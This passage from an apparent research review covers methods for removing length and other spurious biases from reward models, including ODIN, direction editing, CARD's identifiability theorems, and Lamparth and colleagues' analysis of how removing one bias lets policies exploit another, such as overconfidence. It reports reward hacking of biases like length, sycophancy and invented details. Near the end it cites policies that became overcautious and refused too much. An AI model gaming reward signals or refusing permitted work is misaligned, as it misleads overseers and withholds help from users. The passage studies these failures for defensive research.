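The right side is zero only if the average score is the same at every length. So if a reward model is uncorrelated with a perfectly fitted curve, its scores have no trend in length, not even a U-shaped one. The LOWESS correction also removes the trend, by subtracting it. Both methods remove average quality at each length along with the bias, and both average over all prompts.

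The fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in places fell slightly. A constant penalty per token would have corrected short responses too little or long ones too much.

We can use published accuracies to calculate how often each reward model chooses the longer response, as with ODIN above. The table compares these rates with how often people chose the longer one.

| Test data and base model | People | Ordinary reward model | ODIN | Bias fitting |
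|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, Vicuna-7B | 66% | 78% | 73% | not tested |
| Anthropic dialogues, Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 65% | 63% | 57% |
| Anthropic dialogues, Gemma-2-9B | 58% | 69% | 63% | 54% |

Bias fitting came closest to the human rate in both comparisons. Overall accuracy changed little, from 70.1 to 69.8 percent with Qwen and from 66.4 to 67.3 percent with Gemma. But it fell by 7 and 12 points, respectively, on pairs where people preferred the longer response, and rose by 9 and 19 points on the others.

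The paper argues that the fall is not a loss of ability, because a model that always picked the longer response would be right on every pair of the first kind. That is true, but a model that could no longer recognise useful detail would show the same fall. The policies provide better evidence. With Qwen and DPO, the length-controlled win rate over the starting model rose from 58.6 to 62.2 percent, and the ordinary win rate rose from 61.7 to 67.3 percent, even though responses were about 30 percent shorter.

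### A length weight that depends on the prompt

Bu and colleagues keep the length head but let the prompt decide how much it counts. Their reward is

r(q, y) = r_Q(q, y) + g(q) · r_L(q, y)

A third head computes the weight g(q) from the prompt alone. The quality and length heads are trained under ODIN's restrictions, and the weight is learned from the preferences. For example, the weight could be large for a prompt that requests an explanation and small for one that requests a date. This drops the assumption that the length term is the same for every prompt, and it recovers some of the quality that ODIN discards.

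It may return some of the bias too, because the weight reflects how strongly length predicts annotators' choices for a given kind of prompt. If annotators overvalue long answers to legal questions, the weight for legal questions will be high, just as it would be if those questions needed long answers.

On WebGPT, this model was right on 63.2 percent of pairs, compared with 62.2 percent for the ordinary reward model and 57.9 percent for ODIN. A policy trained on it beat the policy from the ordinary reward model in 37 percent of comparisons and lost in 28 percent, with responses of 228 tokens instead of 261. The new model was not more accurate than the ordinary one with the two other base models that Bu and colleagues tried. With Llama-3-8B, its accuracy was 63.3 percent, compared with 64.5 percent for the ordinary model.

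Bu and colleagues call pairs "length-sensitive" when people preferred the longer answer and "length-neutral" when they preferred the shorter one. These labels depend on which answer people preferred, not on whether the prompt calls for a long one. A longer answer may have won because it was correct, so high accuracy on length-sensitive pairs doesn't show that the weight has learned which prompts call for length.

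### Removing a direction from the finished network

Fein and colleagues edit the representation after training, so they need no new preference labels. They collect pairs of correct solutions to the same mathematics problem, one concise and one wordy, and record the network's final internal state h for each. The average state for wordy solutions minus the average for concise ones, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p. For any new text, they then remove the part of the state that lies along it:

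h_new = h − (p · h) p

In a reward model whose last step is linear, with weights w, the edit changes the score by −(p · h)(p · w). The first factor is how strongly the network represents the text as wordy, and the second is the weight the last step gives to wordiness. If the second factor is negative, as it may be in models that penalise wordy answers, the edit removes a penalty instead of a bonus.

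The amount removed depends on the internal state, not on word count, so two texts of equal length can receive different corrections. Both solutions in a pair answer the same problem correctly, so differences in prompt and correctness should largely cancel out of p. The method therefore doesn't assume that quality is unrelated to length in ordinary data.

The direction p still includes everything else that changes when a language model makes a solution wordier, such as additional explanation. If p · w is 0.5, and p · h is 2 for both a padded solution and an essay that needs its detail, each loses one point. Neither loses credit for merits that the network represents in other directions.

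On the mathematics problems, the edit narrowed the gap between concise and wordy correct answers without reducing accuracy on the concise ones. It worked both for the older model that favoured long answers and for newer ones that penalised them. Fein and colleagues also found no significant loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2.

The results were less uniform in the best-of-64 retest by Lamparth and colleagues. The selected open-ended responses improved for four reward models but got worse for AllenAI-Llama-8B, which may have stored something useful in the same direction.

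Removing a single direction let Fein and colleagues reduce biases about length, expressions of uncertainty and the order of answers, but not the models' sycophancy or their preference for the style of particular language models. They suggest that such features are entangled with quality and with one another in the preference data, so removing one direction tends to redirect the bias instead of eliminating it.

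## What do theorems about hidden content variables guarantee?

Few of these training methods come with a proof that the part they keep is quality. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) try to provide one. They assume that hidden variables generate each text, prove that under certain conditions a network can recover the variables unrelated to a bias, and train the reward model on only those variables.

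### The hidden variables

Let T be a prompt with its response. The model is

T = g(Z)

where Z is a list of n hidden variables, such as accuracy, tone and wordiness, and g is an unknown function that turns them into text. The function is invertible, so each text corresponds to exactly one setting of the hidden variables. These variables may influence one another.

A *surrogate* S is a measured quantity that stands in for the bias, such as length or the presence of a phrase. The hidden variables that statistically depend on S form the spurious group, Z_S, and those independent of S form the content group, Z_C.

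The aim is to recover Z_C as a group, without identifying each variable in it separately. Suppose the group consists of accuracy a and clarity k. A network that outputs a + k and a − k has recovered the group, because a and k can be computed from those two numbers. A network that outputs a plus the length has not, because length is outside the group. Recovering the group is enough for a reward model, which can learn the required function of the variables from the network's outputs.

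### Why texts alone do not determine them

*Independent component analysis* (ICA) recovers independent hidden sources from their mixtures. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews when this is possible. If the mixing is linear, the sources can be recovered as long as they do not follow normal distributions (bell curves).

Independence alone may not be enough to identify the hidden variables, for example when they are normally distributed. Let accuracy a and length l be independent, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Then (a + l)/√2 and (a − l)/√2 are also independent, with the same distributions. A generator that starts from these two mixtures can first convert them back to a and l, and so produce exactly the same texts. We therefore can't tell from the texts which pair is the real one.

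If g can be any smooth invertible function, the problem arises for every distribution. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain it with a construction that Darmois published in 1952. Given two quantities, u and v, the construction replaces v with its percentile among cases with the same u. That percentile is spread evenly between 0 and 100 at every value of u, so it is independent of u. But u could itself be a mixture of accuracy and length, so a mixture can look like an independent source. Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised the result in 1999. There are infinitely many solutions, and *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (2021) notes that they have no trivial relation to one another. This ambiguity is much wider than in the additive split, where only functions of the characteristic can move between the two terms.

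More information can remove this ambiguity. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe proofs that use an observed variable, such as time segment or country, whose value changes the distributions of the sources. The recovered sources must be independent within every segment or country, so each one adds constraints.

### When a surrogate is available

In the first theorem of Ng and colleagues, the surrogate S plays this role. The main condition is *sufficient variability*. It concerns every event A that has positive probability and that Z_C alone does not define. For each such event there must be two values of S with

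P(Z is in A | S = s₁) ≠ P(Z is in A | S = s₂)

In words, the probability of anything that involves the spurious variables has to change with S. The proof then works by contradiction:

1. Fit a model that reproduces the joint distribution of texts and S, and whose learned content variables are independent of S.
2. Any event defined by the learned content then has the same probability at every value of S.
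3. If the learned content depended on Z_S, some such event would involve Z_S, and its probability would have to change with S. This contradicts step 2.
4. The learned content therefore depends only on Z_C. Because the map from true to learned variables is invertible, no information about Z_C is lost.

The argument extends one in *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation* (2023), which needs at least 2m + 1 values of S for m spurious variables. Ng and colleagues state that their version needs only two, and it allows the hidden variables to depend on one another. In *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains*, Shrestha and Fu (2024) give a theorem that holds with as few as two domains (datasets with different styles), assuming that content and style are independent. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) drops the independence assumption but keeps a variability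 condition.

### How demanding the variability condition is

Two values of S are not enough when the hidden variables are continuous. Suppose S records whether the instructions asked for a short or a long response, and lengths follow a bell curve centred on 200 words in the first group and on 300 in the second, with the same spread. The event of a length between 200 and 300 words involves length, but by symmetry it is equally likely in both groups, so the condition fails.

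The conclusion fails too. Let accuracy be unrelated to length and S, and suppose the network learns

accuracy + ((length − 250) / 100)²

as its content variable. Distance from 250 words has the same distribution in both groups, so this variable is independent of S. Anyone who knows it and the length can work out the accuracy, so the model still reproduces every text. But a reward model that used it as content would give a bonus to very short and very long responses.

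The example works for any two continuous distributions of length, not only bell curves. We can combine a range of lengths that is more common in one group with a range that is more common in the other, and adjust their widths until the two ranges together are equally common in both groups.

Adding more values of S can rule out this example but not the next one. Let accuracy a and clarity k be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, both unrelated to length. Now rotate them by an angle θ that grows with length:

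u = a cos θ + k sin θ
v = −a sin θ + k cos θ

At every length, u and v are again independent with the same distributions, so no surrogate for length can reveal the rotation. If θ is 0 degrees at 100 words and 90 degrees at 500, u is accuracy in the short texts and clarity in the long ones. A reward equal to u would change with length even if accuracy and clarity stayed the same.

The variability condition excludes such cases, so the proof is valid, but the condition also excludes the settings where people would want to use the theorem. Shrestha and Fu's theorem has the same problem. Because content is independent of style in their model, the event that accuracy is above its median in a long text or below its median in a short one has probability one half in every domain. Their condition therefore can't hold for continuous content.

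The proof by Ng and colleagues also assumes that every combination of hidden variables can occur at every value of S. This assumption, a form of overlap, rules out using the exact word count as the surrogate if length is also one of the hidden variables, because a 100-word text can't have a hidden length of 300.

### Content as whatever is independent of the surrogate

Even where the theorem applies, the content it recovers excludes any aspect of quality that depends on S. Suppose good responses are accurate and thorough, and thorough responses are usually longer. Thoroughness then depends on S, so it belongs to Z_S by definition, and the reward model never receives it.

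Huang and colleagues assume that quality is mean-independent of length, an assumption that can be tested against quality labels. Ng and colleagues instead define content so that independence holds by definition. The theorem doesn't address whether the discarded variables contain any quality, which remains a factual question.

This can lose more than subtracting a length curve does. Subtraction changes the rewards of two 300-word responses by the same amount, so the more thorough one keeps its higher reward. A reward model that can't detect thoroughness doesn't reward either response for it.

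### Several raters instead of a surrogate

The second theorem needs no measured surrogate. It uses the rewards that different people give to the same kinds of text. Rater k gives

R_k = W_k · Z + noise

where the weights W_k are zero for every hidden variable that this rater ignores. The theorem has four conditions:

- The distribution of a rater's rewards determines the underlying value W_k · Z, as it does with normal noise.
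- The hidden variables vary in all n directions across texts.
- At least n raters have linearly independent weights, meaning that no rater's weights are a combination of the others'.
- Raters who use the same variables weigh them in varied proportions, so that no fixed combination of those variables cancels out for more than a negligible share of them.

The first three conditions ensure that the learned variables are a linear mixture of the true ones. To undo the mixing, the method requires each rater's rewards to depend on as few learned variables as possible. Suppose one rater uses accuracy and length, and another uses accuracy and formatting. If the network replaced accuracy with accuracy plus length, the second rater's rewards would depend on three learned variables instead of two. According to the theorem, the variables that all raters use are identifiable as a group.

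A corollary equates this shared group with content under two further assumptions: every rater uses every content variable, and no spurious variable is used by all raters. The table shows what happens with three raters when these assumptions hold and when they fail.

| Rater 1 uses | Rater 2 uses | Rater 3 uses | Counted as content |
|---|---|---|---|
| accuracy, clarity, length | accuracy, clarity, formatting | accuracy, clarity | accuracy, clarity |
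| accuracy, clarity, length | accuracy, clarity, length, formatting | accuracy, clarity, length | accuracy, clarity, length |
| accuracy, clarity, length | accuracy, formatting | accuracy, clarity | accuracy |

In the second row, everyone likes length, so length counts as content. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a unanimous spurious factor "would be indistinguishable from a true causal one". In the third row, one rater doesn't care about clarity, so clarity doesn't count as content. Adding raters can only shrink the shared group, which makes it less likely to include a bias but also less likely to include all of quality.

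A single rater is enough to exclude length, but only if that rater's weight on it is exactly zero. If every rater likes length even slightly, it is not excluded. The data requirements are also heavy. With 50 hidden variables, at least 50 raters must give numerical rewards, but preference datasets usually record only which response won.

### What the experiments test

Ng and colleagues turn the first theorem into a method called CARD. It trains a *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses each text into a few variables and then reconstructs it, to learn separate content and spurious variables. A penalty keeps the content variables independent of S. CARD then trains an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model on the content variables alone.

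On synthetic data with two values of S and 20,000 examples of each, they predicted the true content variables from the learned ones and vice versa. The average R², the share of variation explained, was 0.83, where 1 is perfect recovery. The average doesn't show whether the error was mainly lost content or leaked bias.

Two text experiments used planted biases. In the first, the phrase "Yes, you are right." usually accompanied correct answers during training. In the second, positive shoe reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. The test sets varied the strength of these links. The table gives the lowest accuracy across the test sets, and its second row gives the result for the penalty from *Beyond Reward Hacking*.

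| Reward model | Agreement phrase | Review topic |
|---|---|---|
| CARD | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Independence penalty | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

CARD was clearly the most robust, although 60 percent is a modest accuracy for judging whether a review is positive. A further comparison suggests that much of this gain came from the autoencoder. On the review data, a reward model trained on both groups of learned variables had a lowest accuracy of 55 percent, and one trained on the spurious variables alone had 53 percent. Dropping the spurious variables raised the lowest accuracy only to 60 percent, but it reduced a measure of reliance on the topic from 0.42 to 0.15.

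These results support the method more than the theorem. If the two kinds of prompt in the first experiment were equally common, about 80 percent of the training responses with the phrase were correct. Correctness was therefore related to S, so it falls outside the theorem's definition of content, even though the reward model has to judge it. Neither text experiment involved length, and none of the experiments tested the theorem about raters.

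### When invariance requires independence

Ng and colleagues describe their learned content as counterfactually invariant, meaning that it would stay the same if someone changed only the spurious characteristic. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) proposed this standard in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Nobody observes the same text with another value of the characteristic, so they worked out what an invariant prediction implies for ordinary data. The answer depends on how the data arose:

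- **The text causes the label**, as when readers vote on whether a product review is helpful. If the review's sentiment and the votes are related because of a common cause, such as the type of product, an invariant prediction must be independent of sentiment overall.
- **The label causes the text**, as when a reviewer's star rating shapes what the reviewer writes. An invariant prediction must then be independent of the film's genre among reviews with the same rating. It may still differ between genres overall, because some genres may get better ratings.
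- **The text causes the label, but the sample is selected** in a way that links the label to the characteristic. If that link is purely spurious and has no common cause behind it, independence is again required only among texts with the same label.

Preference labels usually belong to the first or third case, because people read the responses before choosing. If an unobserved common cause links length to people's choices, the reward should be independent of length overall. If the link exists only because developers discarded many pairs in which the short response won, the reward should be independent of length given the label.

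The wrong penalty can do harm. In a test where ratings shaped the text, Veitch and colleagues made a meaningless change to the words "the" and "a". With the penalty that conditions on the label, altering these words flipped 1.4 percent of predictions. With the overall penalty, at least 2.8 percent flipped, and strong versions of it reduced accuracy. On real reviews where the label had caused the text, the overall penalty made predictions more sensitive to swapped adjectives.

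These rules assume that the part of the text that the characteristic doesn't affect is also statistically independent of it. Veitch and colleagues call this assumption their main limitation, because the penalty discards too much when a common cause, such as the prompt, affects both.

Independence also doesn't guarantee invariance. Fawkes and Evans (2023) give an example in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that can be adapted to length. Suppose a reward model gives half of all texts a point if they are long and the other half a point if they are short. If length is unrelated to which half a text belongs to, long and short texts have the same distribution of rewards. Yet switching any text between long and short changes its reward. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions limits how often this happens.

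They also show that strict invariance can be too strong a requirement. When all variables are discrete, the only invariant functions in almost every causal model are those that ignore everything the characteristic affects. For example, if asking for a longer response changes every feature of the text, the only reward invariant to that request is a constant.

### What three-way choices can identify

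Other theorems concern whether richer preference data can identify more than pairwise choices can. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) model the values that people place on several responses as jointly normal. If the values of two responses are positively correlated, people who like one more than average tend to like the other more than average too.

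Pairwise choices can't identify these correlations. The table compares two populations choosing among responses A, B and C, all equally valued on average.

| | A beats B | A beats C | B beats C | Best of three: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values unrelated | 50% | 50% | 50% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| Values of A and B almost identical | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25%, 25%, 50% |

In the second population, people who like A also like B, so A and B split their supporters, which can be seen only in the three-way choice. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that choices of the best among three responses identify all the means and correlations, apart from an overall shift and scale.

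They identify the total value people place on a response. If everyone adds half a point for a long response, its mean rises by half a point, and no number of three-way choices can show whether that half point reflects quality or bias. If only some people like length, their choices create correlations among the long responses. Those correlations could show that tastes differ, but not which taste is right.

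### What anchored ratings can identify

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models that give each response a mean r and a standard deviation s, which represents disagreement. In these models, pairwise choices leave the scale undetermined as well as the level, because multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same positive number changes no pairwise probability.

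Fang and colleagues resolve this with two *anchors*, fixed thresholds τ₁ < τ₂ that might stand for "acceptable" and "good". Let z₁ and z₂ be the points on a standard normal curve that correspond to the shares of judgements above each threshold. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and 84 percent of judgements put a response above 0 while 50 percent put it above 1. Then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 1. If 69 percent put it above 0 instead, the mean would still be 1 but the standard deviation would be 2.

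Anchors give each response an absolute level, so they can also determine the offsets between prompts, which pairwise training leaves undetermined. But they don't separate quality from a bias that all the judges share. Suppose every judge adds half a point to the first response because it is long. The shares above the thresholds become 93 and 69 percent, and the formulas return a mean of 1.5, which includes the bonus. Fang and colleagues derive the anchor labels from other reward models or from language-model judges, which may have the same preference for length.

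Data that hold content fixed address the separation more directly. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) studies pairs of versions of the same item that share content but differ in style, and proves conditions under which a network can recover the content variables as a group. For texts, such pairs would have to come from rewriting, so content would mean whatever the rewriter leaves unchanged. If the rewriter adds facts when lengthening a response, those facts would count as style.

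## Does the split still hold once a policy is optimised against it?

All the theorems above concern texts from a fixed source. As a policy trains on a corrected reward, its texts change, so the estimated bias may no longer fit them. Even an exact correction can change the policy in unwanted ways. Lamparth and colleagues study both problems.

### Why an estimated bias depends on the data

Suppose a reward model adds 1 point per 100 words up to 300 words and nothing for further length. If the evaluation data contain responses of 100 to 300 words, and quality is unrelated to length among them, a straight-line fit correctly finds a bonus of 1 point per 100 words. If the policy then writes 300 to 500 words, every response gets the same 3-point bonus, but subtracting the fitted line takes 2 more points from a 500-word response than from a 300-word one.

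The estimate can also go out of date because the relation between quality and length changes. Suppose the score rises by 0.6 points per 100 words in the evaluation data. Of this, 0.4 is quality, because longer responses contain more facts, and 0.2 is bias. If the policy learns to pad its responses, the quality part drops to zero and the right correction is 0.2, but the fitted correction still subtracts 0.6.

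The additive equation can hold for every text in both examples, but the estimate of b, which came from one reward model on one set of texts, fails. Liu and colleagues note in *BiasReducer* that existing methods for editing a finished reward model apply a fixed correction to a bias named in advance. Such a correction does not adjust when the texts change.

Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with DPO in which the dependence on length did change. A policy trained with DPO has an implicit reward, the one for which that policy would be optimal. This reward correlated only weakly with length on the preference data, but substantially on the policy's own responses. A length penalty during training made the responses shorter, but in 11 of 12 penalised settings, length explained 19 to 37 percent of the variance in the implicit reward on the policy's responses.

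*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward can already have large errors on texts close to those the starting model writes. Optimisation can then exploit these errors even without producing new kinds of text, by making those texts more common.

### A check that passes by construction

Lamparth and colleagues describe how a reward depends on several characteristics by its *linear reliance*. Take a list of characteristics c₁ to c_K, such as length, expressed confidence and the number of bullet points. The linear reliance is the list of weights g₁ to g_K for which g₁c₁ + … + g_Kc_K comes closest to the reward on the evaluation data, in average squared error. If c stands for the whole column of characteristics, the weights are

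g = (E[c cᵀ])⁻¹ E[c r]

To correct for characteristic i, a *projection* subtracts its part of the fit:

r_new(x) = r(x) − gᵢcᵢ(x)

Recomputing the linear reliance on the same data after subtracting gᵢcᵢ from the reward gives a weight of zero for characteristic i and leaves the other weights unchanged. The formula for g is linear in the reward, so the new weights are the old ones minus the weights for gᵢcᵢ. The best fit to gᵢcᵢ is gᵢcᵢ itself, so those weights are gᵢ for characteristic i and zero for the rest.

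As with a subtracted length curve, the check therefore passes regardless of whether the removed part was bias or what the policy does later. LOWESS passed a similar check in the best-of-64 retest without consistently improving the selected responses, although it is not a projection of this kind.

The weights depend on both the reward and the evaluation data. In one of Lamparth and colleagues' simulations, the reward contains both a spurious characteristic, which we can call length, and its square. On evaluation data centred on the starting model's average length, the weight on length is 1.0. On data centred 1.5 standard deviations lower, it is −1.4, because the squared term falls as length rises in that range. Correcting the reward with the first estimate removes a bonus for length, while correcting it with the second adds one. After optimisation from the same starting model, the first correction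 lowers the true reward by 0.10 and the second raises it by 0.14.

### How removing one bias can increase another

Even a weight that is the same on all data can mislead, because characteristics are correlated with one another. In one hypothetical case, the reward is length plus confidence (how certain a response sounds), and both bonuses are unearned. Both characteristics are measured in standard deviations from the starting model's average, and they follow bell curves with a correlation of −0.5, as they might if longer responses hedge more.

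As before, the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by exp(r/β), apart from a constant, where β is again the weight of the drift penalty. For a single characteristic y with reward weight w, this gives

exp(−y²/2) · exp(wy/β) ∝ exp(−(y − w/β)²/2)

The bell curve keeps its width, and its centre moves by w/β. For several characteristics, the shift in their averages is

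shift = Σw / β

where w is now the list of reward weights and Σ is the covariance matrix, which here has ones on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere. With β = 1, the shifts are as follows.

| | Weights on length and confidence | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 1 and 1 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 |
| After removing length | 0 and 1 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0 + 1 = 1.0 |

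The correction removes exactly the length bonus and leaves the weight on confidence at 1, but the policy's shift towards confident responses doubles. The length bonus had held confidence down by favouring long responses, which tend to sound less certain.

Because the reward is exactly linear, its weights are the same on any data, so recomputing them on the trained policy's own responses would again give 0 and 1. In this example, only the change in average confidence reveals the problem.

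### Success, substitution and overcorrection

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy optimised on the original reward with one optimised on the corrected reward. They measure the difference in average true reward and check whether the average of any spurious characteristic, other than the targeted one, has changed.

| True reward | No other spurious characteristic changes | Another spurious characteristic changes |
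|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They call the two lower cases on the right *reward bias substitution*. Measured changes are almost never exactly zero, so they treat any change within the margin of statistical error as zero.

The definition does not require the new bias to cause the harm, although the name suggests that it does. In the Gaussian example, we can add quality as a third characteristic with weight 1, uncorrelated with confidence, and let it be the true reward. Removing the length bonus then lowers average quality by the correlation between length and quality. If that correlation is 0.3, average quality falls by 0.3, whether or not confidence changes.

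This also means that a perfectly estimated correction can count as overcorrection. If confidence is left out, the reward is length plus quality. Average quality under the policy is then 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 standard deviations above the starting model before the correction and 1.0 after it, even though the correction removed only unearned reward. Quality falls because the length bonus had also pushed the policy towards quality, and without it the reward is weaker relative to the penalty for drift.

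Multiplying the corrected reward by 1.61, which restores its original root-mean-square size on the starting model's responses, reverses the result. The policy then drifts as far as it did before the correction, but average quality is 1.61, so the correction now counts as a success. Lamparth and colleagues define a rescaled correction of this kind and warn that it can lead to a different classification than the ordinary correction does.

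Their test for overcorrection applies smaller fractions of the subtraction. Without rescaling, every fraction lowers quality here, so the test would wrongly suggest that the correction had removed real information.

### What scores on the evaluation data cannot show

In the first of two theorems, Lamparth and colleagues show that no score computed from the evaluation data can always distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the score uses the original reward, the corrected reward, the measured characteristics and the true reward of every text.

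The proof gives four cases that look identical on the evaluation data but have different outcomes. In each case, the learned reward is length + confidence + quality, the true reward is quality, and the correction removes length. The three characteristics are uncorrelated in the evaluation data. The cases differ only in how these characteristics are correlated in the starting model's responses. The table sets β to 1 and uses 0.1 for a correlation that the proof only requires to be small and positive.

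| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Since the evaluation data, both rewards and the true reward are the same in all four rows, every score is the same too.

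The third row is an odd example of substitution because the shift in confidence falls from 1.5 to 1.0, so the policy exploits that bias less than before. It still counts, since the definition includes changes in either direction. The theorem doesn't depend on this decrease. If the correlation between length and confidence is −0.5 instead, the shift in confidence rises from 0.5 to 1.0, as in the earlier example, and the rest of the proof still works.

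The theorem holds because the outcome depends on how often characteristics occur together in the starting model's responses, and the evaluation data contain no information about that. The theorem therefore applies to fixed benchmarks such as RewardBench, which developers use to compare reward models regardless of which policy they later train. If the evaluation data instead come from the starting model and β is known, reweighting each response by exp(r/β) gives an estimate of what the optimised policy will do. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that the estimate is unreliable when the optimised policy writes responses that the starting model rarely produces.

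Metrics that use only rankings also don't measure the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on the policy as halving β. A correction that changes the spread of the rewards can therefore alter the policy in a way that ranking accuracy doesn't measure.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but evaluation scores are still useful predictors. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with performance after best-of-n selection and 0.61 with performance after reinforcement learning. Another study they cite compared four reward models. The one with the highest RewardBench score, 79.8, produced the weakest policy, and one that scored 73.6 produced the best. But the policies' average results differed by only 1.2 points, and each came from a single run.

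### Which measurements are enough

By the second theorem, we can determine the outcome if we also have, for each of the two optimised policies, the average true reward and the average of every spurious characteristic. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by exactly these averages. In practice, someone has to train or select with both rewards and examine the responses.

The theorem has several assumptions:

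- The rewards and characteristics are bounded on the starting model's responses, so that the optimal policies and their averages exist.
- No characteristic is an exact linear combination of the others.
- For almost every text in the evaluation data, another possible response to the same prompt differs in one characteristic and matches on the rest. This is a form of overlap, and it can fail. A five-word response has no room for twenty exclamation marks.
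- The true reward is available, at least as an average over each policy's responses.
- Someone has declared which characteristics are spurious.

The last assumption again depends on what counts as quality. Lamparth and colleagues call a characteristic spurious if it makes no difference to the expected true reward once the prompt and the other characteristics are fixed. Length often doesn't meet this definition, because longer responses can be more informative. When it doesn't, it counts as relevant to quality, and a correction for flattery that made responses much longer would not count as substitution. Preference data cannot fully determine which characteristics are spurious. Lamparth and colleagues reply that anyone who tries to remove a bias toward a characteristic has already declared it spurious.

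Averages can also hide changes. If a correction raised confidence in half of a policy's responses and lowered it equally in the other half, average confidence would stay the same and the method would detect no substitution.

In practice, they recommend best-of-n selection or a short training run with the corrected reward, starting from at least two models of different origin. Developers should then report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy, the true reward or an independent judge's assessment, and the spread of the reward scores before and after the correction. The second theorem also covers DPO, because it requires only the policies before and after the correction.

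Automated searches can suggest other biases to add to the list. Wang (2026) uses a language model to propose possible biases from sampled responses and their rewards, then tests how strongly the reward model favours each one. This doesn't require training a policy, but a bias found this way may never appear in a policy, so someone still has to measure it there.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

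Lamparth and colleagues tested for substitution in a real training run. The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and the reward model was Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the five that Fein and colleagues examined. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that generates several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests. The reward was

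r(x) − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They trained four policies with different random seeds at each setting, for 600 steps.

They then tested the policies on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers academic subjects, and 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, which require a free-form answer. For TriviaQA, the policy also had to state the probability that its answer was right. The table gives averages over the four seeds. Its last row is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one.

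| | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Confidence separates right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The stronger penalty shortened responses from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, but free-form accuracy fell from 0.56 to 0.41 and stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without a penalty left accuracy and confidence at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused both changes. Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution, with confidence as the new bias.

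The experiment shows clearly that a length penalty can do damage that does not show up in response length or on a standard multiple-choice test. The evidence that confidence replaced length as a way to earn reward is weaker. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, but 0.15 of that increase comes from lower accuracy and only 0.04 from higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the trained policies earned more reward by sounding confident. They propose checking this by comparing the reward model's scores with stated confidence among responses to the same prompt, with length held fixed. They also did not measure whether the penalty led policies to refuse more questions, though they consider this an unlikely explanation.

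Their explanation is plausible because reward models often penalise expressions of uncertainty, as Fein and colleagues found, and a length penalty discourages such expressions. In another experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, otherwise identical responses scored higher when they ended with a higher numerical confidence. The reward model in the training run had other biases that the policy could exploit. In Wang's audit, it favoured 10 of 17 candidate attributes that a strong language model judged undesirable, including invented supporting details and triple spaces between words.

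Lamparth and colleagues also chose the penalty's size in advance instead of estimating the bias. At λ = 8, a response loses 8 points for every 100 tokens. Training without a penalty added only 12 tokens to the average response, so there may have been little length bias to remove, although a 256-token limit also restricted growth. The weaker penalty brought length back to about the starting model's level. Its effects on accuracy and confidence were at or near the edge of statistical significance, which Lamparth and colleagues attribute to having only four seeds. Another possible explanation is that serious damage begins only when a penalty pushes responses well below their original length.

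The size of the damage is also uncertain. The 95 percent interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 without a penalty. The study used one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and a single language model graded all the TriviaQA answers. Sycophancy, measured by how often a policy abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it, did not change significantly.

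An earlier experiment cited by Lamparth and colleagues offers some support. It tested the same form of penalty on three other language models, and a GPT-4 judge's ratings still declined late in training. The policies had become overcautious and refused too much. The study gave examples of these refusals but did not compare how often penalised and unpenalised policies refused.

### Thirty published corrections

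Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning, including most of the methods described in earlier sections. None of these works reported the evidence needed, under Lamparth and colleagues' second theorem, to show that a correction succeeded.

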